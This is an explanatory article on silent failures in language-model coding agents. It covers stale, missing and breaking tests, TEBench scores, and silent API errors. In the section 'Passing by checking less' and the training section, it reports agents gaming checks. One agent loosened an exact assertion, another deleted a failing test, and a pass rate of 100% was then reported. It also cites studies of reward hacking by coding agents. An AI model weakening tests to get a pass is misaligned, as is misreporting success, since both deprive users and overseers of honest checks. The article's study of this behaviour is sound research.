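# Silent failures in language-model agents: problems that raise no error

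## What is a silent failure, and how does it differ from one that breaks execution?

A silent failure is a wrong result, or a lost function, that produces no error. The program runs to the end, the tests pass or the server returns a success code, but the result is wrong. Programmers dealt with such failures long before artificial intelligence, but they are particularly difficult for language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to choose the actions for a task, such as editing a file, running a command or querying a database. An agent relies mainly on the output of its actions to track its progress, and after a silent failure that output looks like success.

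### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request. The request goes into a prompt with instructions and a list of available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. If it produces a tool call, the program around the model executes it and appends the output to the prompt, and the model reads the longer prompt and chooses again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, which ends the turn. In this basic loop, the turn can end without any separate check that the work is right.

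The harness is the program that runs the model's tool calls and adds the results to its prompt. The model gets information about the files or the server only through that text. If the text doesn't report a problem, the model can find it only by working out that the content makes no sense or by requesting another tool call that reveals it.

Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works* divides the coding agent's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In its example, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits those files, and runs the tests again. The agent uses the error output to decide where to start, and it stops when the second run produces no errors. If nothing fails on the first run, the agent has no error to start from and can't use the error's disappearance to tell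 when it is done.

### Execution signals

An execution signal is anything the machine reports when code or a tool runs badly, such as a failed test, an exception (the error a program raises when it cannot continue normally), an error code or a timeout. For tools, many of these signals follow an open standard, the Model Context Protocol, whose *Tools* (2026) gives a server two ways to report a failure. If the request itself is defective, for example because it names a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error with a numeric code. If the tool exists but could not do its job, the server returns an ordinary result with a field named `isError` set to true and a text that explains the problem. In the specification's example, a travel date is in the past, and the error text includes the current date. The specification recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can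 correct the request and try again.

A successful weather lookup has the same structure, except that `isError` is false. That value means only that the server reported no problem, so the temperature could still be wrong. The standard also allows a tool to publish an output schema, a formal description of what a result must look like, and recommends that the client check results against it. A schema can require the temperature to be a number, but an incorrect number would still pass that check.

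A failure is loud if an execution signal reveals it and silent if none does. Researchers use several names for this distinction. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, call the two kinds explicit and implicit failures. Their explicit failures include timeouts and the HTTP error codes 404 (not found) and 429 (too many requests). Their implicit failures are responses with a valid structure but a corrupted meaning, such as a negative stock count after a late inventory update.

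The example is mild because anyone who reads "minus 12 in stock" can see that something is wrong, even without an error code. If a shop has 4 items left and the tool returns 40, the number looks plausible, so the failure is much harder to catch. Both failures are silent because neither raises an error, regardless of how odd the output looks.

### What a passing test establishes

In software, most execution signals about correctness come from tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and compares the result with an expected value. The comparison is an assertion. Here is a complete one, in Java:

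```java
@Test void addsTax() {
    assertEquals(120, priceWithTax(100));
}
```

If `priceWithTax(100)` returns 120, the test passes. If it returns anything else, the assertion raises an exception and the testing software reports a failure, usually with the expected and actual values.

So a pass shows only that the assertion held. This test doesn't check what the function does with a price of zero, or whether 20% is still the right rate. If the rate has risen to 25% and nobody has updated the code or the test, the test passes even though the price is wrong. A project's test suite may contain thousands of such comparisons, each reflecting what somebody thought worth checking when they wrote it. Developers have to update the tests when the code changes.

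### One change to jsoup, and what it did to the tests

In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the tests that need attention after a code change into three types. They illustrate all three with one commit (a saved set of changes) to jsoup, an open-source Java library for reading and editing HTML. The commit is also a task in TEBench, their benchmark for coding agents.

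The jsoup library can pretty-print HTML, adding line breaks and indentation so that people can read the code. HTML has block elements, such as a `<div>`, which can hold a whole section of a page, and inline elements, such as a link or a word in bold. The method `isInlineable()` determines whether an inline element stays on the current line or moves to a new, indented one. The first inline element in a block should move to a new line, but before the commit it stayed on the current line if blank text, such as a single space, came before it. The release notes of jsoup (2023) for version 1.16.1 list the same bug. The fix changed 12 lines of source code, and the developer then had to repair, revise or write five test methods in three files.

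Three existing tests failed as soon as the new code ran. One of them, `nestedAnchorElements01()`, expected links to appear inline, but the new code put them on their own indented lines. Tests that fail to compile or run correctly after a code change and need repair are called breaking tests. They are loud failures, and someone can find them by running the right tests, without understanding the change. But the three tests were in two packages (separate folders of the project), so someone who ran only the test file closest to the changed method would have seen one failure and missed the other two.

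A fourth test, `unwrap()`, still passed. Before comparing the output with the expected text, it called a helper function, `stripNewlines()`, that removes line breaks. The commit had changed where the line breaks go. A simplified version, with invented HTML, shows the effect:

```java
String html = "<div> <b>Hello</b></div>";

// Old code prints:  <div><b>Hello</b></div>
//
// New code prints:  <div>
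//                    <b>Hello</b>
//                   </div>

@Test void breaks() {
    assertEquals("<div><b>Hello</b></div>",
                 prettyPrint(html));
}

@Test void stillPasses() {
    assertEquals("<div><b>Hello</b></div>",
                 stripNewlines(prettyPrint(html)));
}
```

The first test compares the printed text as it stands, so it fails on the new layout. The second calls `stripNewlines()`, which deletes each line break and the indentation after it, so the old and new output are identical when the assertion runs. The test therefore passes with or without the fix. This is a stale test, one that still passes after a code change but no longer properly checks the changed behaviour. The jsoup developer revised `unwrap()` to compare the formatted output directly. The three coding agents whose edits Shang and colleagues show in detail repaired all the breaking tests but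 left this one unchanged.

The developer also wrote a new test, `inlineInBlockShouldIndent()`, which checks that an inline element inside a block gets the same indentation whether ordinary text, a line break or a blank space comes before it. No earlier test had covered those cases together. A missing test is one that should be added because a code change introduced or exposed behaviour that no test covers. Its absence is silent because there is no test to fail.

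These labels involve some judgement. The evidence that a test is breaking comes mostly from the machine. Shang and colleagues call a test stale if it passes on the new code but the developer changed it anyway, so that label depends partly on one person's decision. For example, the `unwrap()` method in jsoup removes a tag and keeps its contents, and another maintainer could reasonably hold that a test of unwrapping should not check line breaks. The definition also misses tests that the developer should have revised but overlooked. The developer's edits are a sensible standard, and probably the best one available at scale, but they do not perfectly identify which tests had gone out of date.

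### A wrong number with a success code

In the other common kind of silent failure, an agent requests data from an outside service and gets a response that looks normal but contains the wrong data.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a commercial people-search service. The researchers searched for vice presidents at firms with 51 to 200 employees. When they wrote the range as "51,200", the format the vendor expects, the service found 28,417 people. When they wrote "51-200", it found 160,884. Leaving the range out also returned 160,884, so the server must have discarded the filter it could not read. Every response carried HTTP status 200, the standard code for success. An agent that reported the larger figure would have overstated the answer more than fivefold, with no error in its record of the task.

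Another mistake on the same service was easier to notice. When the job title was written as "vice_president" instead of the vendor's "vp", the service returned zero results, again with status 200. Li and colleagues point out that an empty result at least looks suspicious to a careful reader, unlike a large, plausible one.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines this kind of failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. (An API is the interface through which one program queries another.) In the cases the paper studies, the response is well formed and consistent with itself, so the fault can be found only by making further queries. In the people-search case, the evidence was that two counts matched, and an agent that made only one call would not have had the second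 count.

The mechanism is similar to that of `unwrap()`. The test deleted the line breaks before comparing the output, and the server deleted the condition before counting the people. Each deletion removed the information that would have exposed the problem, so the last step ran without raising an error.

### Precision, recall and F1

Because no signal marks a silent failure, measuring how well an agent finds them means comparing the items it flagged with a list of the real cases. Three numbers summarise the comparison. Precision (P) is the share of flagged items that really have the problem. Recall (R) is the share of items with the problem that the agent flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

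$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a code change makes 10 tests stale, and an agent flags 15 tests, including 6 of the stale ones. Its precision is 6/15, or 40%, because the other nine tests it flagged are sound, and someone has to review them unnecessarily. Its recall is 6/10, or 60%, because it missed four stale tests. Its F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 48%.

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. Suppose the project has 1,000 tests. An agent that flagged every one would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%. The ordinary average would be 50.5%, but F1 is about 2%. Plain accuracy would be an even worse measure, since an agent that flagged nothing would be correct on 990 of the 1,000 tests.

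What counts as flagging depends on the study. Shang and colleagues compare the tests the agent changed with those the developer changed, rather than asking the agent for a list. For an existing test, the agent has to modify or delete the same method as the developer. For a new test, it only has to add at least one test to the file where the developer added some, because it can't be expected to guess the names the developer chose.

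On the jsoup commit, an agent that repaired only the three breaking tests would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 60% (three items out of five) and an F1 of 75%, and its last test run would show no failures. Under the same rule, if the agent also improved a test that the developer had left alone, that edit would count as a false alarm, however useful it was.

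## How much worse do coding agents do on stale tests than on broken ones?

On TEBench, the benchmark that includes the jsoup commit, coding agents averaged an F1 of 59.9% at finding breaking tests, 52.9% at finding missing tests, and only 35.8% at finding stale ones. Shang and colleagues published these results in May 2026, after running seven agent configurations on 314 tasks. A stale test gives an agent no failure to follow, and the 24-point gap between breaking and stale tests directly measures how much that matters. How far to trust the size of the gap depends on how the researchers chose the tasks and what they counted as stale.

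### Building the tasks

Shang and colleagues started with 17 Java projects from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs often used in testing research. They dropped three that don't use Maven, the build tool their scripts depend on, which left 14 projects with 67,670 commits. Without running any code, the first filter kept commits, mostly from 2019 onwards, that changed both the tests and the production code (the part of a project that does its work). It removed those that altered only imports, annotations or comments, which left 6,169 commits.

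For the second filter, the researchers built two versions of each commit, one with all the changes and one with the new production code but the old tests. They ran the tests on both and compared the results and the coverage, meaning which lines and branches of the code the tests execute. They discarded a commit if it didn't build, if it had unrelated failures, if its test edits changed neither the results nor the coverage, or if those edits had no verifiable link to the code change, which left 561 commits. Finally, they removed merge commits, test changes shorter than 5 lines or longer than 200, and repeated edits to the same test method, leaving 314 tasks from 10 projects.

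The median task changes 34 lines of source code and 32 lines of test code, so most are fairly small. But in 236 of the 314 tasks the developer changed more than one test method, and 63 tasks involve tests in more than one package. Stale tests occur in 207 tasks, missing tests in 199 and breaking tests in 172, with 219 tasks containing more than one type.

Each task has three versions of the project. The first is the project before the commit. The second, which the agent receives, has the new production code with the old tests. The third is the full commit, and the developer's test edits in it serve as the answer key. An edited test counts as breaking or stale depending on its result in the second version.

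### What the agents had to do

Shang and colleagues gave all seven configurations the same prompt. They told the agent that the source code was up to date but the tests might be outdated, and asked it to find and update the outdated tests. The agent could not edit production code or look at later commits. They suggested that it read the code change, inspect and run the relevant tests, check the coverage of the changed code, make minimal edits and run everything again. The agent could stop once the relevant tests passed and adequately covered the changed code, and they warned it that passing tests alone were not enough.

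This is more help than an agent usually gets. A developer who asks for a bug fix may not mention the tests, so agents could easily miss more stale tests in ordinary work than they did here.

However, the prompt never described a test that passes but has stopped checking the changed behaviour, and an agent can't find one by following the prompt's coverage rule. In jsoup, the test `unwrap()` prints HTML through the code that the commit changed, so the lines it runs count as covered even though the test then deletes the line breaks that changed. An agent could follow every instruction, including the one about minimal edits, and still leave `unwrap()` unchanged. Shang and colleagues chose a single prompt to keep the comparison fair, and they acknowledge that tuning it for each configuration could raise the scores.

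### Scores by type

A configuration is an agent program combined with a model. Shang and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 Codex. They also ran OpenCode, an open-source agent, with Sonnet 4.6 and with four models whose weights anyone can download. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Configuration | All tests | Breaking | Missing | Stale |
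|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 47.1 | 59.6 | 54.1 | 35.0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 37.4 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 48.3 | 58.8 | 51.2 | 35.6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen3.5 | 48.2 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 36.0 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 49.3 | 60.6 | 53.9 | 37.1 |
| OpenCode, Kimi-K2.5 | 48.5 | 60.7 | 52.6 | 35.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 50.0 | 33.4 |

The three types rank in the same order in every row, and the best score on stale tests is 21 points below the worst score on breaking tests. Overall scores range only from 45.7% to 49.4% across configurations, and Sonnet 4.6's scores in two different agent programs were within 1.2 points of each other.

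Shang and colleagues attribute the limit to the difficulty of the task, not to any particular model or agent. That may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish it from other explanations for the narrow range of scores. All seven configurations used the same prompt and stopping rule, which may have led them to stop at similar points. And if some of the developers' edits were a matter of taste, no agent could predict them, which would lower every score by a similar amount.

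F1 also obscures how similar recall was for the two silent types, missing and stale tests. Averaged over the seven configurations, recall was 68% for breaking tests, 45% for missing tests and 42% for stale ones. Recall is easier to interpret than precision for a single type, because an unnecessary edit matches nothing in the answer key and so has no obvious type. Missing tests have a higher F1 than stale ones because their precision is better, and they are also scored more leniently.

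### Are stale tests easier to repair than to find?

Shang and colleagues also scored the quality of the agents' edits, which changes the order of the types. Breaking tests again come first, at 72.7%, but stale tests are second at 65.0% and missing tests last at 60.7%. They say stale tests score higher than missing ones because a stale test needs only a small change to an assertion once the agent has found it, whereas the agent has to write a missing test from scratch.

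The repair score has three parts. Executability is 0 if the edited tests don't compile, 0.5 if they compile but some fail, and 1 if all pass. Coverage overlap is the share of the lines (or branches) covered by the developer's tests that the agent's tests cover too, counting only the changed methods. Similarity is the number of tokens (words and symbols) that the two sets of edits have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. The combined score is

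$$s = s_{\text{exec}} \times (0.3\, s_{\text{line}} + 0.3\, s_{\text{branch}} + 0.4\, s_{\text{sim}})$$

except that similarity gets the full weight if the developer's edits left the coverage unchanged. For example, if an agent's tests all pass, match the developer's coverage completely and share half the tokens, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 80%.

Most of the lost points come from low similarity. Executability was between 88% and 99% across the configurations, while similarity was between 48% and 54%. Low similarity doesn't necessarily mean a bad test, because two people can write the same check differently.

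The next table shows both scores for each combination of types, averaged over the seven configurations.

| Types in the task | Tasks | Finding (F1, %) | Repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking only | 58 | 62.0 | 84.2 |
| Stale only | 33 | 33.1 | 78.4 |
| Missing only | 4 | 68.8 | 41.7 |
| Breaking and missing | 45 | 74.3 | 63.5 |
| Breaking and stale | 24 | 29.8 | 75.4 |
| Stale and missing | 105 | 34.8 | 58.2 |
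| All three | 45 | 64.8 | 65.5 |

Weighting the table's four rows that include stale tests by their number of tasks gives exactly 65.0%, so the repair score for stale tests is an average over all 207 tasks with a stale test. Of those tasks, 174 also contain other types. The average also includes tasks in which the agent never touched the stale test. On this group of tasks, coverage overlap was between 77% and 91%, although the agents edited only about 42% of the stale tests. Much of the repair score therefore came from something other than editing the right test.

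The 33 tasks with only stale tests are cleaner evidence, and their repair score of 78.4% is close to the 84.2% for tasks with only breaking tests. Stale tests are plausibly easy to repair once someone points them out. In jsoup, for example, the developer only had to compare the formatted output directly. To measure this properly, researchers would have to give the agent a stale test and score the edit, or count only the stale tests the agent found by itself.

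### Does a stale test spoil the rest of the task?

Shang and colleagues call stale tests a "poison factor", arguing that an agent has more trouble finding all the affected tests when a task includes a stale one. Three comparisons in the table are consistent with this. F1 falls from 62.0% to 29.8% when stale tests are added to breaking ones, from 68.8% to 34.8% when they are added to missing ones (though the 68.8% is based on only four tasks), and from 74.3% to 64.8% when they are added to a mix of both.

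Tasks with both breaking and stale tests should score lower than tasks with breaking tests alone, because stale tests are harder to find and count towards the same score. If stale tests did not also hinder the search for breaking ones, the mixed tasks should score between 33.1%, the score for stale tests alone, and 62.0%, the score for breaking tests alone. They score 29.8%. This is the best evidence that stale tests hinder that search, but it comes from only 24 tasks.

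This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results on tasks that combine breaking, stale and missing tests, where agents score 64.8%, higher than on breaking tests alone. Shang and colleagues suggest that the missing tests provide explicit signals that partly compensate. But a missing test produces no execution signal, and adding missing tests to stale ones raises F1 only from 33.1% to 34.8%.

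A more likely reason is that the tasks with all three types of test come largely from one project, jsoup. Of the 56 jsoup tasks, 48 include a breaking test, 42 a stale test and 50 a missing test. At most 28 tasks (8 + 14 + 6) therefore lack at least one type, so at least 28 have all three. That is at least 62% of the 45 such tasks in the benchmark, whereas jsoup accounts for 18% of all tasks. At most 6 of the 24 tasks with only breaking and stale tests can come from jsoup, and at most 8 of the 105 with only stale and missing tests.

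Comparing those rows therefore mostly means comparing jsoup with other projects, mainly the Apache Commons libraries. If the affected tests are easier to find in jsoup, that alone could produce the recovery. Task size also matters, because a task with all three types needs at least three test edits, and F1 was 53.2% on tasks where the developer changed four or more test methods but 22.7% where they changed one.

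So the "poison" claim remains unproven. A direct check would compare, within a single project, how many breaking tests agents find in tasks with and without a stale test. If stale tests disrupt the search, agents should miss more breaking tests when a stale one is present.

### How reliable is the "stale" label?

The label depends on a developer's decision, so some of the edits behind it may be optional tidying. In *TESTEVO-BENCH*, Wang, Wang and Nie (2026) applied a rule from earlier research to 105 Java repositories. The rule treats a test as obsolete if the test and the code changed together. It picked out 1,369 test methods, but running them confirmed only 1,138 as broken. The researchers describe the other 231, about one in six, as mostly refinements, stronger assertions and optional improvements in coverage.

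The jsoup developer gave the `unwrap()` test a stronger assertion. Shang and colleagues treat that edit as part of the right answer, while Wang and colleagues would exclude it as optional. Both choices are defensible. The old test could no longer detect a mistake in the new layout, but other tests in the project could, so the edit added less protection than it appears to on its own.

TEBench's second filter removes some cosmetic edits by dropping commits whose test edits affect neither results nor coverage. But because it applies to whole commits, a cosmetic edit to a passing test could still enter the answer key as stale if another test in the commit broke and needed repair. The stated rule would also discard a commit whose only test edit tightens an assertion in a passing test, because the test passes before and after and runs the same lines. Yet this is the clearest case of a stale test.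 `unwrap()` is in the benchmark because the same commit broke three other tests.

Only one remedy earns credit under the scoring, too. If an agent left `unwrap()` as it is and wrote a new test that checks the line breaks, the project would be protected against the same mistakes, but the agent would get no credit for the stale test.

Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests that some of these edits are hard for any method to predict. They retrained CEPROT, a 2023 system by Hu and colleagues that judges from the text of the code whether a test is obsolete. Trained on the broad rule, it found 74% of the tests that execution had confirmed as broken. When the answer key also included edited tests that were not broken, recall fell to 60%. If both test sets have the same makeup as the full data, CEPROT found almost none of the additional tests. The lack of an error message can't explain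 the difference, because CEPROT doesn't run the tests and so had no error messages for the broken ones either. CEPROT is small by current standards, and a model that is better at interpreting code might find more of them. But the result would also make sense if many of the edits were optional.

Running the tests can confirm that one is broken but not that one is stale, so mistakes in the answer key mainly lower the scores for stale tests. The real gap is therefore probably smaller than 24 points, though nobody has measured by how much. Shang and colleagues also didn't measure a human baseline by giving the half-finished commits to other developers and seeing which tests they would edit. If a second maintainer of jsoup agreed with the first on only 60% of the stale tests, an agent's recall of 42% would be much closer to human performance than to the theoretical maximum of 100%.

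### Other benchmarks give the agent the test

Most earlier work can't be used to check these results, because it skips the search for the affected test. CEPROT is given a method before and after a change, along with a test already paired with that method. According to *Fix the Tests* (2024), it first decides whether the test is obsolete and then updates it. CEPROT's evaluation set also had problems. *Automated Test Case Repair Using Language Models* (2024) had to exclude 30 examples when reusing it, including 12 in which the test was identical before and after the supposed update.

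*REACCEPT* (2024) gives the same three inputs to a large language model. In a preliminary trial, the model tended to treat a test as obsolete whenever the associated production code changed. The researchers then gave it general principles for deciding when an update is necessary. A paired test can be stale as well as broken, so these systems address part of the problem. But the model handles one test at a time, while an agent working on jsoup has to choose among the tests in 84 files.

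Other methods start from a test that someone has already identified as needing work. *Unit Test Update through LLM-Driven Context Collection and Error-Type-Aware Refinement* (2025) describes a method that runs the updated test, classifies any error, such as a missing symbol or a failed assertion, and applies a correction strategy for that type. This works only if the test produces an error. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) aims to produce updated tests that have adequate assertions and run without errors, but it also receives the affected test as input.

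Wang and colleagues released a newer benchmark, TestEvo-Bench, in July 2026. Its update track has 509 tasks and includes only tests whose old version fails on the new code. The prompt names the test file, the methods to update and the production methods that changed. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 74.4% of tests, averaged by task, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 74.6%. These models are newer than the ones tested on TEBench, but their scores don't show progress on stale tests, because TestEvo-Bench has no stale tests and the agents didn't have to find the tests that needed updating.

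In the other track of TestEvo-Bench, the agent writes new tests for a code change, and the prompt requires each test to pass on the new code and fail on the old. Across four configurations, 17% to 20% of the tests passed on both versions. Such a test runs without error but doesn't detect the change it was meant to check. Stale tests have the same defect, but here the agents introduced it themselves.

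*TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026) defines outdated tests without relying on a developer's decision about what to edit. The benchmark has 1,539 tasks in Python, Java and Go. For the update tasks, the researchers replaced a test file with an older version and left the production code current. They kept a case if the old tests failed, or if coverage or the mutation score dropped by at least 5%. Mutation testing inserts small faults into the code, such as a reversed condition, and counts how many the tests detect. A drop in that score is fairly objective evidence that passing tests have become weaker.

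Bruches and colleagues' update category combines tests that fail with tests that pass but check less, so its results don't allow a comparison between the two. The model also receives the right test file to rewrite, so it doesn't have to search a project for it. GPT-5, the best of six models, reached a pass rate of 42.4% over all task types with up to three attempts. All the models showed smaller gains in mutation score on update tasks, which may reflect the difficulty of silent cases but could have other causes.

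The search itself is starting to get more attention. *An Exploration of Agentic Information Fusion for Test Maintenance Prediction* (2026) introduces a system of cooperating agents that only identify which existing tests need modification or deletion after a code change. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (September 2026), a survey, still finds much more work on generating tests than on maintaining them as a project evolves. It also points out that in ordinary work a failing test may be outdated or may have caught a new bug, and the agent has to decide which. TEBench avoids this difficulty by telling agents that the production code is correct.

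None of the six models on TEBench is at the frontier in December 2026, and Shang and colleagues' repository listed only the original seven configurations in May. TestEvo-Bench includes later models, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they had only failing tests to update. These benchmarks therefore don't yet show whether stronger models find more stale tests, though they may well do so.

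## Why do agents miss what does not fail?

On TEBench, agents found most broken tests by running them, and they usually stopped once nothing failed. Shang and colleagues call this an "execute-fail-fix" loop and blame it for the stale tests agents missed. Their main evidence is one recorded run of Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 Codex on the jsoup commit. The run shows how an agent can miss a stale test, but other causes could produce the same scores.

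### The jsoup run

Codex CLI first read the source code change and searched the tests for related keywords. It then ran one test class, `ElementTest`, where one test failed because its expected HTML still had the old layout. The agent corrected the expected HTML. It also wrote a new test and had to fix that test's expected output before it passed.

At this point two more tests were broken in `HtmlTreeBuilderStateTest`, in a different package, but the agent found them only when it ran the full suite. Shang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent relied on failures and did not work out in advance which tests the change would affect. The agent updated both tests and ran everything again. All the tests passed, the coverage of the changed code was adequate, and the agent stopped.

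The stale test, `unwrap()`, passed throughout, so nothing in the output drew attention to it. Claude Code and OpenCode, both running Sonnet 4.6, also left it alone, and the four configurations with open-weight models did no better in any important respect. Claude Code even added a comment to one of the broken tests explaining why the output had changed, but it didn't revise the passing test that hid the effect of that change.

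The new test Codex CLI wrote was also narrower than the developer's. It covered ordinary text before an inline element but not the blank text that the bug fix was about.

### Why the stopping rule can't expose a stale test

An agent could stop when the relevant tests passed with adequate coverage, when the remaining failures were clearly unrelated to the commit, or when another run produced no new signal to act on. All three conditions depend on what the machine reports. The prompt included a warning that a pass was not enough, but the suggested check was another machine report, from JaCoCo, a tool that records which lines the tests execute.

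Coverage shows that a line ran, even if no assertion depends on what the line did. Suppose a shop starts charging 5 for shipping on orders under 50:

```java
// Before the commit, total() just returned the price.
int total(int price) {
    if (price < 50) return price + 5;
    return price;
}

@Test void checksTotal() {
    assertTrue(total(30) >= 30);
    assertTrue(total(80) >= 80);
}
```

The test passes on both the old and the new code. It runs every line and both branches of the condition, so line and branch coverage are 100%, but it only checks that the total is no lower than the price. It would still pass if the fee were 500, or if the code charged the fee on large orders instead of small ones. An up-to-date test would require totals of exactly 35 and 80.

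Call the test suite with the loose assertions $S$ and the suite with the exact ones $S'$. The main stopping rule is

$$\text{stop}(S) = \text{pass}(S) \;\wedge\; \text{cov}(S) \ge c$$

where $c$ is whatever coverage the agent considers adequate. Both suites pass and both have 100% coverage, so $\text{stop}(S) = \text{stop}(S')$. The rule gives the same answer whether or not anyone has repaired the test.

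The same holds for any stale test that already runs the changed lines. A coverage report can help when a stale test no longer reaches the changed code and no other test does, because it then shows a gap. jsoup had no such gap, because the tests that had broken also ran the changed code.

Mutation testing distinguishes the two suites. It could insert faults that change the fee to 500, reverse the condition, or subtract the fee instead of adding it. The loose test detects only the subtraction, while the exact test detects all three.

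Tests in real projects also run a lot of code that they barely check. *Mind the Gap* (2023) compares coverage with mutation scores across a large set of Java projects, and in well-covered files the mutation score is often far lower. Wang and colleagues measured coverage and mutation scores for tests that agents running Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had just updated. The tests that passed covered about 79% of the lines in the changed methods but detected only about 45% of the inserted faults. The developers' own versions scored about 80% and 47%, so the weakness isn't specific to agents. Even test suites chosen to maximise the mutation score detected few of the faults in code written by language models, according to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026).

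A test with no assertion is the extreme case, since it fails only if the code raises an exception. Two studies bear on how often agents write such tests, but they measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2% of them. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, looked at whole test methods and counted only those with no assertion of their own. In pull requests (proposed sets of changes) to Java projects, these made up 6.4% of added test methods where agent involvement was detectable and 10.6% where it was not.

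### Passing by checking less

The loop can also create silent failures. If only a pass counts, an agent can loosen or remove a failing test.

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) documents both. It covers 300 consecutive reports, over 126 days, from a system of agents that wrote and repaired user-interface tests for a business web application. Lee doesn't name the model. The tests fell into ten families of scenarios. Seven families converged, which Lee defines as ending with all of the family's remaining tests passing.

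In one of the seven families, a test required a value to be exactly 5, written `expect(value).toBe(5)`. On the fourth repair attempt, the agent changed this to `expect(value).toBeTruthy()`, which accepts any number except zero. In another family, a navigation test kept failing until the agent deleted it on the seventh retry. The final report gave a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests. If these two families are not counted as converged, the convergence rate falls from 70% to 50%.

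Both edits turned a failure that raised an error into a silent one, and the weakened assertion has the same defect as the shipping test. Lee argues that the system had no model of what each test was supposed to verify, so it could only optimise for a pass. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from two cases in one system, and no second person checked Lee's classification of the outcomes.

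Milanese and colleagues looked for weakened tests in 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects accepted between January 2025 and April 2026. Among the test methods modified in pull requests with agent involvement, 0.79% lost all their assertions, compared with 0.49% in other pull requests. A few projects account for most of these losses, and some may be harmless edits that moved the checks into a helper function. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

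Their measure would also miss Lee's example, because `toBeTruthy()` is still an assertion. Pull requests involving agents removed tests less often than others of the same size in the same project. That is mildly reassuring, but reviewers may have rejected the worst edits before they entered the data.

### Is the missing signal the cause?

The missing signal is the most direct explanation. It fits the jsoup run well, and it fits the scores, since agents do best on the only type of test that produces a failure. But agents still edited about 42% of the stale tests on TEBench, so Shang and colleagues go too far when they say that the loop "structurally" prevents agents from detecting stale tests. The stopping rule can't identify a stale test, but an agent may still notice one while reading the code, or happen to edit it along with nearby tests.

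Stale tests may also be harder to connect to the change. For comparison, Shang and colleagues ran a simple program that flags every test that calls a changed method or class and is in a file that imports a changed class. Only 2% of its flags were correct. Although it ignores whether tests pass, it found 73.8% of the breaking tests and 59.1% of the stale ones, a gap of about 15 points, compared with 26 points for the agents.

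So even a program that doesn't use failures finds fewer stale tests than breaking ones, presumably because more of the stale tests depend on the changed code indirectly. Agents search differently from this program, so subtracting its gap from theirs wouldn't measure the effect of lacking a failure signal. But the comparison suggests that the signal's absence explains only part of the agents' difficulty.

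### Does training teach agents to stop at a pass?

Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) calls a reward that depends on passing every test a standard recipe. *SWE-RM* (2025) lists Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5 among the models trained on test results, and TEBench evaluated newer models from both families, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5. Such training could plausibly lead agents to treat a task as finished once its tests pass.

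The reward may also give no credit for maintaining tests. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) describes a set-up that restores the original tests before grading, so that an agent can't pass by tampering with them. This precaution is sensible, but it also discards useful edits, so an agent that repaired a stale test would get the same reward as one that ignored it.

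Some evidence suggests that rewards of this kind encourage agents to exploit weak checks. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that incomplete tests let agents earn full credit during training without solving the task. Repairing the tests as training went on cut this behaviour from 36.9% to 0.06%.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, trained mostly on example answers, exploited flaws in the tasks 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, did so 12% to 16% of the time. Their training after the base stage also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Both studies are also more about agents gaming a check, as in Lee's two cases, than about agents overlooking a test that passes.

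Another result counts against a simple version of the explanation. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with a reward that depended only on tests. As training progressed, the model explored the code more and checked its work in more varied ways, including on outside benchmarks. This may be because the tests were hidden until grading, so the agent couldn't rerun them until they passed.

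What the reward measures also matters. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes training a Qwen-3.5 model to write tests that distinguish correct code changes from incorrect ones, which raised its success rate from 22.2% to 62.2%. Agents can evidently learn to write more discriminating tests if training rewards it.

None of these studies measured how many stale tests a model finds before and after training, so the idea that training causes the blind spot is plausible but still a conjecture.

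### Do agents run out of edits?

Shang and colleagues also suggest that agents make a roughly constant number of edits whatever the size of the task. When the developer had changed one test method, agents changed about 3.6 on average. An agent that made only three or four edits, all to broken tests, would leave the stale tests unchanged.

Their other figures don't support this well. On tasks with four or more changed methods, the agents' precision and F1 were both 53.2%, so recall must have been about the same. This means the agents flagged about as many tests as the answer key contains, so they apparently edit more on larger tasks. Agents also did badly on tasks that had only stale tests, where they had no broken tests to fix. A limit on edits could explain some misses in large tasks, but in small ones the agents made more than enough edits and chose the wrong tests.

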